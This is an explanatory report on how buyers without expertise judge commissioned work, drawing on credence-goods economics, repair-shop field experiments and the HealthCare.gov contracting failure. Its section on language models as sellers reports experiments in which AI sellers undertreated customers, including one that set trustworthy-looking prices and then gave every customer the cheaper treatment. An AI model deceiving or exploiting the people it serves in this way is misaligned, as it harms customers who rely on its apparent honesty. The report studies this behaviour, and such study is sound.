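# How buyers without expertise judge the work they commission from contractors and AI systems

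## Why commissioned work is hard to judge

People and organisations often pay for work that they could not do themselves and cannot fully check, such as a repair, a computer program or a consultant's report. AI systems now supply some of this work. For example, the owner of a small shop has to decide how much stock to order for the winter. She gives three years of till records to an AI agent (an AI system that uses software tools to complete tasks with many steps) and asks for a sales forecast. Twenty minutes later she has nine pages with charts, a month-by-month table and a paragraph on method. The totals look about right to her. But the agent may have treated the month when she closed for repairs as a fall in demand, or counted returned goods as sales, and she has no way to tell.

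In this report, the buyer is the person who commissions the work and decides whether to accept it. The supplier is the human or AI system that does the work and delivers it. Economists call these two the principal and the agent, but "agent" now also means a kind of AI system, so "buyer" and "supplier" are clearer here.

### What the buyer cannot see

*The Economics of Agency* (Arrow, 1984) divides the buyer's difficulties into hidden action and hidden information. Hidden action is mostly the supplier's effort. Arrow's example is the doctor. Patients go to doctors because doctors know more than they do, and for the same reason they cannot check whether the doctor was as diligent as possible. Arrow pointed out that the problem arises because effort only partly determines the result. If effort alone determined it, the buyer could infer the effort from the result. A careful sales forecast can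 be wrong because the winter turns out mild, and a careless one can be right by luck, so even next spring's sales figures will be weak evidence about the quality of the work.

With hidden information, the supplier knows something that the buyer does not, and watching the supplier work does not help much. The shop owner could read the AI agent's complete log, see that it threw out eleven unusual days, and still not know whether it should have. One of Arrow's examples is a decentralised socialist economy, where each production unit knows better than the central planners how much it could make, and may conceal this in the hope of easier targets.

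One remedy in the theory is to tie pay to results. Arrow observed that doctors' fees don't work this way, and he attributed such gaps between theory and practice partly to the cost of writing, understanding and enforcing a contract with many conditions. Much evaluation also relies on standards that nobody could have written down beforehand, as when a professor marks an essay. Buyers of commissioned work often have to judge by such standards too, but without the professor's knowledge of the subject.

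*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on Jensen and Meckling's 1976 account of the costs of delegation. They identified three: what the buyer spends on monitoring the supplier, what the supplier spends on assuring the buyer, and the value the buyer still loses because the supplier makes different decisions than the buyer would have made.

### Search, experience and credence

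*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) sets out the usual classification of goods by when buyers can judge their quality. Clothes are a search good, because shoppers can inspect them before paying. Wine is an experience good, because the buyer learns its quality by drinking it. A credence good is one whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it, and the paper's examples are repairs, medical treatment, software and a taxi ride in a strange city. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) remark in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* that customers still worry after paying the bill. The car runs again, but a much smaller repair might have been enough, and a dishonest mechanic can profit from that uncertainty.

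Whether something is a credence good depends on the buyer. Dulleck and Kerschbamer note that a patient with medical training may be able to tell whether a proposed treatment is necessary, in which case the problem may disappear. Similarly, a statistician could inspect the forecast that baffles the shop owner.

How hard the work is to judge also depends on which feature the buyer looks at. Nelson's *Advertising as Information* distinguishes search qualities, which a buyer can judge before buying, from experience qualities, which she can judge only through use. Classifying qualities rather than whole goods suits commissioned work better, because a single deliverable usually has several kinds at once. Suppose the shop owner orders a website. She can judge its look on the screen before she pays, and she learns how reliable it is over some months, including the first busy Saturday. She may never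 learn whether it is secure, because a site with a security hole works exactly like one without until somebody finds the hole. If nobody attacks, she can't tell whether the site is well protected or she has been lucky.

Buyers without expertise are tempted to judge a whole piece of work by the features they can see. Barzel's *Measurement Cost and the Organization of Markets* gives the example of an orange, which is easy to weigh accurately, but people want juice and taste, and the skin hides both. Similarly, a tidy layout has some value, but it is a poor guide to whether the calculations underneath are right.

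### Lacking the skill and lacking the need

Buyers can be ignorant in two ways that are easy to confuse, and Dulleck and colleagues found that economists use "credence good" for both. In the first, customers don't know what they need but can feel the benefit afterwards, like a driver who hears a strange noise under the bonnet. In the second, customers know exactly what they want but can't observe whether they got it, as with organic food or electricity from a low-emission plant. The researchers' experiment uses the first sense.

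The shop owner is closer to the person buying organic food. She does not know statistics, but she knows that her stockroom holds 400 boxes, that the wholesaler accepts no returns, and that a competitor opened across the road in September. No supplier knows these things unless she mentions them. She can also recognise a forecast that answers the wrong question, such as one that predicts revenue when she needs to know how many boxes to order.

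Most buyers at least know the purpose of the work they commission, and this knowledge is easy to undervalue. It lets them reject a deliverable that plainly fails its purpose, but doesn't protect them from one that seems to serve the purpose and rests on an error. A driver, for example, knows that he wants a car that starts in the morning, but he can't tell from that whether he needs a new alternator.

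### Taking part, watching and inspecting

Buyers help to make what they commission by supplying information, decisions and feedback while the work is going on, which is called co-production. Bettencourt, Ostrom and colleagues (2002), in *Client Co-Production in Knowledge-Intensive Business Services*, argue that clients of firms that sell expertise routinely play a critical part in producing the solution and have a large effect on its quality. Zieba and Kończyński, in *Client Co-Production in Knowledge-Intensive Business Services (KIBS)*, add that such a firm's performance depends largely on how well the client communicates its needs, which sometimes takes technical knowledge. A buyer without expertise may therefore struggle to brief the contractor, before there is anything to inspect, and some flaws will be partly the buyer's doing. If the shop owner never mentioned the month of repairs,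 a human analyst could have made the same mistake.

Monitoring, or watching how the work is done, can reveal things that the finished product conceals, such as wiring that is now behind plaster. Harris and Raviv (1979) noted that the quality of what a buyer learns depends on the resources spent on monitoring and the technology available for it. It also depends on whether the buyer understands what they see. Monitoring is better at revealing hidden effort than hidden information, since almost any buyer can see that an electrician left at noon, but very few can tell that he chose the wrong cable.

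Inspection on delivery covers only the finished work. The buyer can read it through, try it out, or test it against a known answer, such as by using the forecasting method to "predict" last winter from the years before it. In practice these activities overlap, and a weekly progress meeting may be both co-production and monitoring. The division also applies to AI suppliers. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that do office and software work, allows for verification during the work, when it can still change what the system does next, or afterwards by the person who asked for the work. It also allows for programs or other AI models to do the checking instead of a human.

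### Two errors, and what a check is worth

The buyer must eventually accept or refuse the work, and either decision can be wrong. The false acceptance rate is the share of flawed deliverables that the buyer accepts. The false rejection rate is the share of sound deliverables that the buyer refuses. A buyer can bring the first to zero by refusing everything and the second to zero by accepting everything, so neither rate means much alone.

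Suppose 30 of 100 deliverables are flawed, and the buyer catches 40% of the flawed ones and wrongly rejects 10% of the sound ones.

| | Flawed | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 18 | 63 | 81 |
| Refused | 12 | 7 | 19 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The buyer accepts 18 of the 30 flawed deliverables, a false acceptance rate of 60%. Those 18 make up 22% of the 81 deliverables the buyer accepts. Without a check, 30% would have been flawed. That is a modest improvement for the effort, and more than a third of the deliverables the buyer rejects are good.

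Whether the trouble is worthwhile depends on the stakes. Compared with accepting everything unseen, the value of a check per deliverable is

The expected value of checking commissioned work is the expected benefit of catching flaws minus the expected cost of rejecting sound work. The benefit is the chance that the work is flawed, multiplied by the chance that the check catches the flaw and by the loss this avoids. The cost is the chance that the work is sound, multiplied by the rate at which the check rejects sound work and by the cost of a wrong refusal.

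Suppose 30% of forecasts are flawed, and a buyer's check catches 40% of the flawed ones but wrongly refuses 10% of the sound ones. Accepting a flawed forecast leads to $1,000 of unsaleable stock, and refusing a sound one costs $200 in delay and repeated work. On average, the check saves $120 (0.3 × 0.4 × $1,000) and loses $14 (0.7 × 0.1 × $200), so it is worth $106 before subtracting the value of the buyer's time. An expert who catches 90% of flawed forecasts and wrongly refuses 2% of sound ones is worth about $267 ($270 minus $2.80) before subtracting the fee. Hiring the expert is worthwhile if the fee exceeds the value of the buyer's time by less than about $161.

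A buyer who could manage without the work can also refuse all of it or never order. By the same arithmetic, that option is worth $300 minus $140, or $160 per deliverable, which is more than the buyer's own check is worth. When flaws are this common and this much is at stake, a buyer who is poor at spotting them does better to order nothing, while a buyer with an expert at hand still gains about $107 over ordering nothing.

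The value of a check depends heavily on the quality of the supplier. If only 5 deliverables in 100 are flawed, the buyer's check is worth $1, because wrongly rejecting sound work loses nearly as much as the check saves. The expert's check is worth about $41. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) shows in a formal model that slight differences in the ability to verify can push workers into sharply different habits.

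Real buyers seldom know any of these inputs. They may never discover a credence flaw in work they accepted, and they rarely check whether work they refused was sound. They can therefore be poor judges for years without any sign of it. To measure the two rates, someone has to know independently which deliverables were flawed.

### When the supplier is an AI agent

An AI system makes it cheap for the shop owner to order the forecast five times in an afternoon, worded differently each time, and compare the results. Large disagreements show that something is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that the forecast is right, since the same model working from the same records may repeat the same mistake. If redoing a sound forecast costs $20 instead of $200, she loses little by wrongly rejecting it, so she can be much stricter. But the loss from a flaw doesn't shrink with the price, and a flawed $2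 forecast can leave her with as many unsaleable coats as a flawed $2,000 one.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of automating work falls faster than the cost of having humans verify it, so checking some tasks stops being economical even where it is technically possible. The paper predicts that people will use the output unverified rather than wait. The prediction comes from an economic model, but the incentive is easy to recognise because spending two hours checking something that took twenty minutes to make feels absurd.

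A polished presentation also becomes weaker evidence of careful work. When a human analyst hands in clean charts and a well-organised argument, they have spent hours on them and probably took similar care over the analysis. An AI agent produces the same polish whether or not the analysis is sound, so buyers who learned to treat polish as a sign of diligence may be misled. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) describes users as staying with a way of working while enough of the output meets their own standard of accuracy. Buyers who cannot see the flaws can therefore stay confident for a long time.

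What the supplier stands to lose also matters. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, analysed markets in which no court enforces quality and buyers can punish poor work only by taking their business elsewhere. They thought the assumption that courts play no role was most realistic for qualities that are hard to measure, like the taste of a hamburger. An AI agent has no income or reputation of its own to lose. The company that sells it has both, but a bad winter for one customer's shop barely affects either.

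*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* finds that much of the difficulty of delegating work remains with AI agents, even though they have no self-interest to conflict with the buyer's. Buyers cannot write down everything they want, and a system told to resolve customer complaints quickly may close them unresolved. It may also rely on sources that the buyer never saw and would have rejected. Unless somebody keeps a record, the buyer sees the results without the steps that led to them. Choosing a supplier is no easier with AI. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) lists incomplete or misleading information about a system's capabilities, before any work begins, among the ways delegation to AI goes wrong.

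A human firm often stands between the buyer and the AI system. *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (2026) describes clients who hire a wealth manager, who in turn commissions analysis from an AI system. The manager is both a supplier to the client and a buyer from the AI system. The paper assumes that the AI system has no goals of its own and no choice about effort. The client can still threaten to leave the manager, which gives the manager a reason to check the analysis but not the ability to check it well.

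## Repairs and other services the customer cannot check

Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2016), in *Insurance coverage of customers induces dishonesty of sellers*, tested whether computer repair shops charge more when somebody else is paying. They brought in computers with a fault they had prepared, so they knew exactly what the right repair was and could compare it with what each shop did and billed for. They told some of the shops that an insurer would reimburse the bill. Shops that were not told about insurance charged about €70 on average. The others charged over 80% more, mainly by supplying unnecessary parts and billing for too much working time.

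According to TechSpot's *You're likely to get charged more*, a news report on the experiment, the researchers visited 61 shops and excluded three that called the computer beyond repair or not worth repairing. Four shops billed for parts they had not installed, and two of these did not know of any insurance. Another five charged for repairs the computer didn't need, and all five knew about the insurance. In a follow-up survey, most shops said the price gap arose because insured customers worry less about costs. Shops apparently adjust their bills to the scrutiny they expect, so a buyer who cannot judge a repair still benefits from looking at the bill.

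### Self-diagnosis and online ratings

The same researchers later tested whether customers can protect themselves with information from the internet. Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2023), in *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices*, slightly loosened the memory modules in identical laptops that had no other faults. This fault makes a laptop beep and leaves its screen black. Websites that interpret the beeps list the memory as the first possible cause and the main board as the second. The correct repair is to push the modules back in, and 28 of 30 shops surveyed said the fault was easy or very easy to diagnose.

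The researchers emailed 119 shops in five German cities before dropping off the laptops. Every email described the symptoms. Some added a guess about the cause from the internet, and others asked the shop to get in touch if the repair would cost more than a stated limit.

| What the email added | Average bill |
|---|---|
| Nothing | €38 |
| Correct guess (memory) | €45 |
| Limit of €50 | €47 |
| Wrong guess (main board) | €85 |
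| Limit of €200 | €87 |

The figure for the wrong guess falls to €67 if one bill of €450 is excluded. The wrong guess and the high limit raised bills significantly, while the correct guess and the low limit made no statistically detectable difference. Customers can't tell whether their own guess is right, so mentioning it raises their bill on average. A price limit doesn't protect them much either, since about a third of the shops given a €50 limit charged more.

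A wrong guess should not make the repair more expensive, because any competent shop would see the real fault on opening the laptop. But a dishonest shop may learn from the guess which expensive repair the customer would believe is needed. Shops claimed unrelated repairs in 10 of 46 cases after a wrong guess or a high limit, compared with 5 of 71 in the other groups. A shop can also cheat after a correct guess, by agreeing that the memory is at fault and selling the customer a new module.

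Customers could see whether the laptop started again. It did in 116 of the 117 cases the researchers analysed, so customers who relied on this test would have accepted nearly all the repairs, including those with the most inflated bills.

Online ratings were more useful. The researchers took laptops with the same fault to 58 shops in Berlin that had at least three reviews each. Shops with above-median ratings charged €43 on average, and the rest charged €60. Reviewers had rated shops mainly on friendliness and on whether the repair worked, and less on price. The shops that did well on these visible qualities also tended to charge less for a repair that customers couldn't assess.

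This is weaker evidence than the email experiment, because researchers cannot assign ratings to shops at random, and the price difference only just reached statistical significance in a one-sided test. The source of the ratings also matters. Yelp, a review site, uses software to separate reviews it recommends from those it considers less reliable, and it recommended only 23% of its reviews of these shops. Positive recommended reviews were associated with lower bills, but positive reviews that Yelp did not recommend were associated with higher bills, as one would expect if some shops had written or bought those reviews.

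### Three kinds of cheating

Kerschbamer, Sutter and Dulleck (2017), in *How Social Preferences Shape Incentives in (Experimental) Markets for Credence Goods*, distinguish three ways sellers exploit customers who don't know what they need. Undertreatment means providing too little to solve the problem. Overtreatment means providing more than the problem requires, such as a new filter when cleaning the old one would do. Overcharging means billing for more than the seller provided, such as billing for a new filter after cleaning the old one.

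Overcharging only moves money from customer to seller, at least until customers become wary and stop buying. Overtreatment also wastes labour and parts. Undertreatment leaves the customer with the problem even after paying, but it is the easiest of the three to notice because, for example, the car still won't start.

### The standard game

Economists study these incentives with a small game. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) uses a version with four sellers and four customers, taken from the 2011 experiment by Dulleck and colleagues. Each customer is equally likely to have a large or a small problem and doesn't know which she has. Solving it is worth 10 to her. An expensive treatment costs the seller 6 and solves either problem, while a cheap one costs him 2 and solves only small problems. Each seller posts a price for each treatment, in whole numbers. Each customer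 then picks a seller or stays out of the market and receives 1.6. Sellers diagnose every problem perfectly and at no cost. Each player takes part only once, so nobody has a reputation to protect.

Without any rules, a seller collects his price whatever he does, so he always gives the cheap treatment and always charges the higher of his two prices. Customers can anticipate this. If the higher price is p, a customer expects

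0.5 × 10 − p = 5 − p

because the cheap treatment solves her problem half the time and she pays p either way. She enters only if this is at least 1.6, so p can be at most 3.4, or 3 in whole numbers. At that price the seller earns 1, and he would earn nothing at a price of 2, so competition between sellers stops at 3. The customer expects 5 − 3 = 2, slightly more than she would get by staying out. The whole market earns 12. Honest treatment would produce 24, since the right treatment costs 4 on average and creates a value of 10 for each of the four customers.

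Under verifiability, the customer can see which treatment she received, so the seller has to charge the price of that treatment. He prefers whichever treatment has the larger markup, and customers can tell which one that is from his price list. With prices of 3 and 7, he earns 1 on either treatment and has no reason to give the wrong one. The customer pays 5 on average and expects a net gain of 5. A seller whose prices favour the cheap treatment can leave her a gain of at most 2, and one whose prices favour the expensive treatment at most 3, so the seller with equal markups should win all the business. This reasoning assumes that a seller who gains nothing by cheating will be honest.

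A liable seller must solve the problem, so he gives large problems the expensive treatment. He solves small ones cheaply but still charges the higher price, because the customer can't see what he did. His costs average 4, so competition brings the higher price down to 5. The customer knows he will overcharge her if her problem is small, but she is guaranteed a solution at a fixed price and again expects to keep 5.

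| Rule | What sellers do, in theory | Customer expects | Seller expects | Market total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Always treat cheaply and charge 3 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Verifiability | Treat correctly and charge 3 or 7 | 5 | 1 | 24 |
| Liability | Treat correctly and always charge 5 | 5 | 1 | 24 |

### What people do in the game

The two rules work equally well in theory, but not in the laboratory. Erlei describes liability as the one rule that reliably kept customers trading in the 2011 experiment. For verifiability, *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) reproduces figures from the conditions with competing sellers. Without rules, the undertreatment rate was 73% and the market achieved 13% of the possible gain over nobody trading. Verifiability lowered undertreatment to 53% and raised the gain to 34%, still far from the 0% and 100% that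 theory predicts. When customers could also recognise sellers from earlier rounds, undertreatment fell to 36% and the gain rose to 46%.

Erlei ran his own version online, with about 300 people as sellers and another 300 as customers. Each person played once under each rule. He measures efficiency as the market's income divided by the maximum, which would be 27% even if everybody stayed out of the market. Efficiency was 61% without rules, 65% with verifiability and 84% with liability. About 35% of customers stayed out under the first two conditions, and about 20% under liability.

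Sellers were more honest than the theory assumes. Only about 30% of them intended to cheat at least one customer, although cheating was profitable and nobody could punish it. Under verifiability, most sellers posted prices that gave them no reason to cheat, but a third of customers still stayed away. A plausible reason is that it is hard to recognise that these prices protect the customer. A customer has to know the seller's costs, subtract them from his prices and work out what he will want to do, whereas anybody can understand a promise that the problem will be solved.

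### Language models as sellers

Erlei then gave these roles to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from October 2024. In the first set of simulations, copies of the model played both sellers and customers. Erlei gave some sellers no objective and told others to maximise their own payoff, to care only about fairness, or to maximise the combined payoff of seller and customer. He simulated 40 markets for each combination of rule and objective.

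Without liability, no AI customer approached a seller in any of these markets. The AI customers always expected to be cheated, and prices were too high for a customer who expected that. Sellers with no stated objective did cheat, but those instructed to maximise the combined payoff treated customers honestly with or without liability. Customers couldn't see that instruction. Under liability, every customer entered and the markets reached full efficiency.

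The next experiment paired human customers with AI sellers instructed to maximise their own payoff. At least 200 customers took part in each of three versions. In one, the model received only the rules. In the other two, it also received data from 300 earlier rounds, played either by AI systems or by people.

| | Human sellers | AI sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency without rules | 61% | 37–38% |
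| Efficiency with verifiability | 65% | 39–43% |
| Efficiency with liability | 84% | 83–84% |

Without rules, 66% of customers approached human sellers, but at most 50% approached AI sellers. Customers were better off staying away from the AI sellers, because four customers who all stay out have 6.4 between them, while groups facing AI sellers ended up with 3.6 at best and slightly less than zero at worst. The AI sellers earned more than human sellers did, so whoever deploys such a system can profit even while the market as a whole shrinks.

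The result under verifiability is more troubling. The model that had seen data from human markets copied the human practice of equal markups, with prices of 4 and 8. Customers trusted these prices and visited it as often as they visited human sellers. The model then gave all of them the cheaper treatment, although it gained nothing from this. In theory, verifiability works because a seller with no reason to cheat will be honest. This held for most of the human sellers but not for the model, so customers who had learned to read prices correctly became easier to exploit.

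Liability protected customers from bad treatment but not from high prices. Sellers using the model without extra data earned 12.4 of the market's income, compared with 5.2 for human sellers.

### Disclosing the seller's objective

A language model's instructions can be written down and shown to customers, which is impossible with a human seller's intentions. In Erlei's last experiment, human sellers could hand their decisions to the model, and most did. In some conditions they also chose its objective. The most popular choices were maximising the combined payoff and maximising the seller's own payoff, and about 20% of those who delegated chose fairness. Erlei then recruited 610 customers and showed the objectives to some of them.

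Without rules, disclosure cut the share of customers choosing a self-interested AI seller from 53% to 11% and raised the share choosing one that maximised the combined payoff from 20% to 58%. Efficiency rose from 52% to 74%, a smaller gain than the roughly 35 percentage points from liability. When every AI seller had to be self-interested, disclosure only drove customers away and didn't improve efficiency.

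Customers in the experiment could trust the disclosure because the experimenter guaranteed it. Erlei points out that without enforcement, every seller would claim a generous objective and the claim would become worthless. Sellers also have a motive not to disclose the model's objective. Without rules, they earned the most (1.9 each) when the model was self-interested and customers didn't know, compared with 1.5 when sellers chose an objective and customers could see it.

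### Markets of newer AI agents

Erlei and Meub repeated the simulations with GPT-5.1, a newer model, in 600 one-round markets and in further markets that lasted 16 rounds. In the one-round markets without rules, customers again stayed away, except from sellers instructed to maximise the combined payoff. Those sellers attracted almost every customer by charging so little that they lost money. Liability again brought every customer into the market.

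The AI customers looked at how high the prices were and ignored the incentives those prices gave the seller. When customers could verify which treatment they had received, self-interested sellers charged 5 and 9 on average, which gave them the same markup on both treatments, and no customers came. Sellers with no stated objective charged 4 and 7, which made the cheaper treatment more profitable. Every customer came to these sellers and was then cheated. An AI agent choosing a supplier for a buyer could make the same mistake.

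Over 16 rounds, prices fell and nearly all customers entered the market, but sellers who had not been told to be generous kept undertreating almost everybody. Letting customers recognise individual sellers raised customers' total income from 103 to 184 when sellers had no stated objective. When sellers were self-interested, however, it lowered that income from 160 to 55, about half of what customers would have had by staying out. These customers kept returning to sellers who had cheated them.

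The size of these effects is less certain than their direction. If half of all problems are large and every seller undertreats, a market can't earn more than 12 a round on average, yet Erlei and Meub report about 15 for one group of sellers that supposedly almost always intended to undertreat. Their comparison with people is also flawed because human sellers in the 2011 experiment earned 1.6 when they had no customers, while the AI sellers earned nothing, so the efficiency scores have different baselines. The undertreatment rates, which are easier to compare, were between 36% and 73% for people, depending on the rules, and close to either 0% or 100% for the AI agents, depending on their instructions.

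### Second opinions

A customer can try to keep a seller honest by consulting another one. Bindra, Kerschbamer and colleagues, in *Reveal it or conceal it*, tested this in computer repair shops by having customers say they already had another expert's opinion. This neither increased the share of successful repairs nor lowered the average price. Kerschbamer and colleagues suggest that the shop can assume such a customer will accept whatever it recommends, because every visit takes time and often costs a fee, and a third visit is less likely to save money than a second. They also describe a study in which a patient told dentists about uploading an X-ray to a website for free advice. The dentists recommended unnecessary treatment only slightly less often, and the difference was not statistically significant.

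The cost of searching for another seller can encourage cheating. In *Doing Less for More*, Xu, Lim and colleagues (2025) model a market where returning to the first seller costs customers less than finding a new one. A dishonest mechanic may then replace some wiring when the engine needs an overhaul. The customer accepts because the job is cheap, and when the car fails again she returns to the same mechanic, who now sells her the overhaul. In this model, customers can be worse off when more sellers are honest, because customers accept recommendations more readily and the remaining dishonest sellers take advantage.

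These results mostly concern second opinions as a threat to the seller. A customer can also use a second opinion as evidence by not telling the second mechanic what the first one said. If both mechanics independently name the same part, she has better reason to pay. If they disagree, she knows at least one is wrong, but not which one, and choosing the cheaper recommendation leaves her open to the wiring trick.

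### Separating diagnosis from treatment

Another remedy is to pay one expert to diagnose the problem and a different one to fix it, so that the first gains nothing by recommending a large repair.

Suppose an honest diagnostician joins the market without rules in the standard game. A customer with a small problem buys the cheap treatment for 3 and keeps 7. A customer with a large problem knows that every seller would cheat her, so she stays out and keeps 1.6. Customers keep 4.3 on average, compared with 2 without a diagnosis, so the diagnosis is worth up to 2.3. Large problems still go unsolved unless the customer can also see which treatment she received or hold the seller liable.

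Separating diagnosis from repair makes little sense when diagnosis is most of the work. In the experiment with the loosened memory modules, shops charged an average diagnosis fee of about €36, and the average bill for the whole repair was €38 when the customer offered no guess about the fault. A separate diagnosis would have nearly doubled the cost, and whoever opened the laptop to find the fault could have fixed it on the spot. Separation also fails if the diagnostician takes a commission from the repairer, or doesn't look carefully because the customer can't observe the effort.

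### Dishonest sellers and incapable ones

In the standard game, the seller always knows the right treatment and decides only whether to provide it. Kerschbamer and colleagues chose a fault that was easy to repair because they wanted to study fraud, not incompetence. Erlei's AI sellers also received a correct diagnosis of every problem, so his experiments show how the model behaved when it was given the answer, but not how often it would have found the answer itself.

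An AI agent may deliver flawed work by mistake rather than to save effort at the shop owner's expense. If it misreads the month when the shop was closed, it may have no indication that anything is wrong. The owner can't learn anything about such mistakes from the agent's prices. Disclosing its objective wouldn't help much either, because an agent with the most generous instructions can still get the forecast wrong. Verifiability would let her confirm that the agent ran the type of analysis she paid for, but not that this was the right type for her records.

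These markets work worse when sellers are unsure of the diagnosis. In both the model and the laboratory experiment in *Diagnostic Uncertainty and Insurance Coverage in Credence Goods Markets* (2020), this uncertainty reduced trade and made customers less likely to receive the right service. But second opinions may be more useful against mistakes than against fraud. A supplier who makes an honest mistake doesn't adjust the answer to what the customer seems ready to believe, so two suppliers with different training and methods may well make different mistakes.

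Liability doesn't depend on the supplier's motive, which is a considerable advantage when the supplier is an AI system, but someone has to establish that the work failed. In the game, customers find out immediately whether their problem is solved. The buyer of a faulty report can demand a refund only after someone has found the fault, and a shop owner with too many coats in spring may blame the weather instead of looking for one. Liability also can't give a supplier skills it lacks. At best, it compensates the buyer afterwards and gives the company behind the system a reason to turn down work the system cannot do.

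## Custom software bought by clients who cannot read it

Unlike a loosened memory module, which has one right repair that any competent shop knows, custom software has no single right answer. The client and the developers work out what the program should do while they build it, sometimes over years, and the client usually pays along the way. Whether the program will work depends in large part on code that the client can't read.

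HealthCare.gov is an unusually well-documented case. The US government opened the website on 1 October 2013 so that people in 36 states could compare and buy private health insurance. It began to fail within two hours, and only six people managed to choose a plan that day. The buyer, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), runs the country's largest public health insurance programmes. It hired one company, CGI Federal, to build the core of the system and another, QSSI, to build the accounts system and a data hub that checks applicants' details against government records.

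*Healthcare.gov* (GAO, 2014), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, covers the main contracts. The US health department's inspector general interviewed 86 officials, staff and contractors for a longer case study of the project (HHS OIG, 2016). CMS employed technical staff and paid outside experts to review the work, so it was not entirely a lay client. But the officials who decided whether to launch the site relied on others to tell them what state it was in.

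### Who was watching the contractors

CMS ordered the core system in September 2011, before it knew how many states or people would use it. It chose a contract that paid CGI Federal's allowable costs, whether or not the company finished the system, plus a fee agreed in advance. GAO thought this might have been reasonable, because nobody could yet specify the product. But the contract left the financial risk with CMS, which therefore needed to monitor the work more closely.

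Nobody below the head of CMS was in charge of the whole project. When the inspector general's office asked who had led it, staff named four different divisions, and several named positions that were vacant. CGI Federal dealt with three kinds of official: a contracting officer, the officer's representative, and a task leader who handled daily technical questions. Only the contracting officer could change the contract. Contractors said these officials gave inconsistent answers to the same question. GAO found that staff had ordered extra work without the authority to do so about 40 times, at a total cost of over $30 million.

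The contract required the usual safeguards, including a quality assurance surveillance plan within 45 days. This document sets out how the client will check the work. CMS officials weren't sure whether they had ever received it. Staff found a copy in June 2014, eight months after the launch, and told GAO that they had relied on their own judgement and experience instead. CGI Federal also left its rate of spending out of its monthly reports. Nobody noticed until a new official took over the monitoring in autumn 2012 and asked for the figure. He could spot the omission without reading any code, because he knew what a monthly report should contain and checked for it.

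### Eighteen warnings

HHS OIG counted 18 documented warnings about the project between July 2011 and July 2013. TurningPoint, a firm that CMS had hired to review the work, wrote 11 critical reports. In February 2013 it found many coding defects, and in April it listed inadequate planning for the site's capacity among the ten biggest risks. These reports went only to technical staff, who could understand the defects. The health secretary commissioned a separate review from the consultancy McKinsey, and it went only to the senior officials who could postpone the launch. The project's chief technician said he didn't know what that review had found.

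CMS officials also took warnings less seriously because they were used to trouble on large projects. They had launched a website for Medicare's prescription drug programme three weeks late and fixed its problems afterwards. One official recalled thinking that major projects are always like this. That was reasonable for someone who couldn't judge the code, because if reviewers criticise every large project, a critical review is little help in predicting whether this one will fail. The inspector general's office studied a single project after it had failed, so its count of warnings doesn't show how many a successful project receives.

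In May 2013 CMS asked CGI Federal to deliver, by 1 July, a simple tool that would let people create accounts before enrolment opened. CGI Federal delivered it late, and CMS found 105 defects in it. This small failure made more of an impression than the reports had. An official later said it was the first real hint of how bad things were, because a company that couldn't deliver the simple part was unlikely to deliver the rest.

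About a month before the launch, CMS asked for a live demonstration of the insurance application. CGI Federal showed still images of the screens instead, but the agency's leaders still did not conclude that the project was in trouble. In the remaining weeks, the company gave two successful live demonstrations, which showed that the application could work but not that it would work for thousands of people at once. After the launch, CMS discovered that some operations queried the database more than 100 times when one or two queries should have been enough, and that the records returned were about ten times larger than they should have been. In a demonstration with one user, faults like these might look like a slight delay.

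Some checks could have revealed such problems, but CMS ran out of time for them. It never completed a test of the whole system because the parts arrived too late. It postponed the core system's formal readiness review from March to September 2013, and then carried out only part of it. On 26 September, limited testing showed that the site could handle far fewer simultaneous users than planned, and CMS asked its hosting company to double the computing capacity within 72 hours.

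Even then, CMS's leaders held no formal discussion of a delay. Some staff and contractors wrongly believed that the law required the site to open on 1 October, but it only required insurance cover to begin by 1 January. Others feared that a late launch would help opponents in Congress repeal the law. CGI Federal didn't ask for more time because it expected CMS to refuse. Checking work is useful only if the result can change the buyer's decision, and it is hard to see what result would have persuaded CMS to delay by that summer.

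### What it cost

| Contract | At the start | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Core system (CGI Federal) | $56 million, September 2011 | $209 million, February 2014 |
| Data hub (QSSI) | $30 million, September 2011 | $85 million, February 2014 |
| Continuing the core system (Accenture) | $91 million, January 2014 | Over $175 million, June 2014 |

GAO attributes most of the growth in the first two contracts to new and changing requirements, which weak oversight made worse. CMS reopened decisions that had seemed final and changed the design of the user interface after CGI Federal had spent months on it. It also paid the company for hours spent correcting defects. CMS believed it could withhold only the part of the fee that related to these corrections, which its staff found hard to tell from other work. It withheld about $267,000, or 2% of the $12.5 million it paid in fees. The fee CGI Federal could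 earn had risen from $3.4 million to over $13 million because the two sides negotiated an additional fee each time the contract grew.

In August 2013, CMS sent CGI Federal a letter that listed faults in its work on HealthCare.gov and threatened to withhold some of the fee. The contracting officer withdrew the letter a day later, after learning that the agency's chief operating officer preferred a different approach. The launch was weeks away and no other company was ready to take over, so CMS needed CGI Federal's cooperation more than it needed to save part of the fee.

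CGI Federal blamed CMS for making decisions late. It had told CMS in weekly reports since February 2012 that this was delaying the work, although its managers later said they should have been more forceful. The data hub is a rough comparison. CMS ordered it from QSSI in the same month as CGI Federal's work and under the same type of contract, but had already built a prototype and could explain much more precisely what it wanted. The hub generally worked at launch, which supports CGI Federal's explanation. However, the hub was also an easier job, and QSSI's accounts system was the first part of the site to jam.

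### What the rescue changed

Three weeks after the launch, the government put a new manager in charge and brought in engineers from leading technology companies. They found that nobody could see how the whole site was performing. One of them said they often learned from CNN, at first, whether it was running. CMS bought monitoring tools that showed traffic, speed and errors on shared screens, and moved the work to one centre, where managers assigned tasks by skill, regardless of which company a person worked for. It also hired QSSI to coordinate the contractors. The board that approved software changes had often cancelled its meetings before the launch, but now it met every day.

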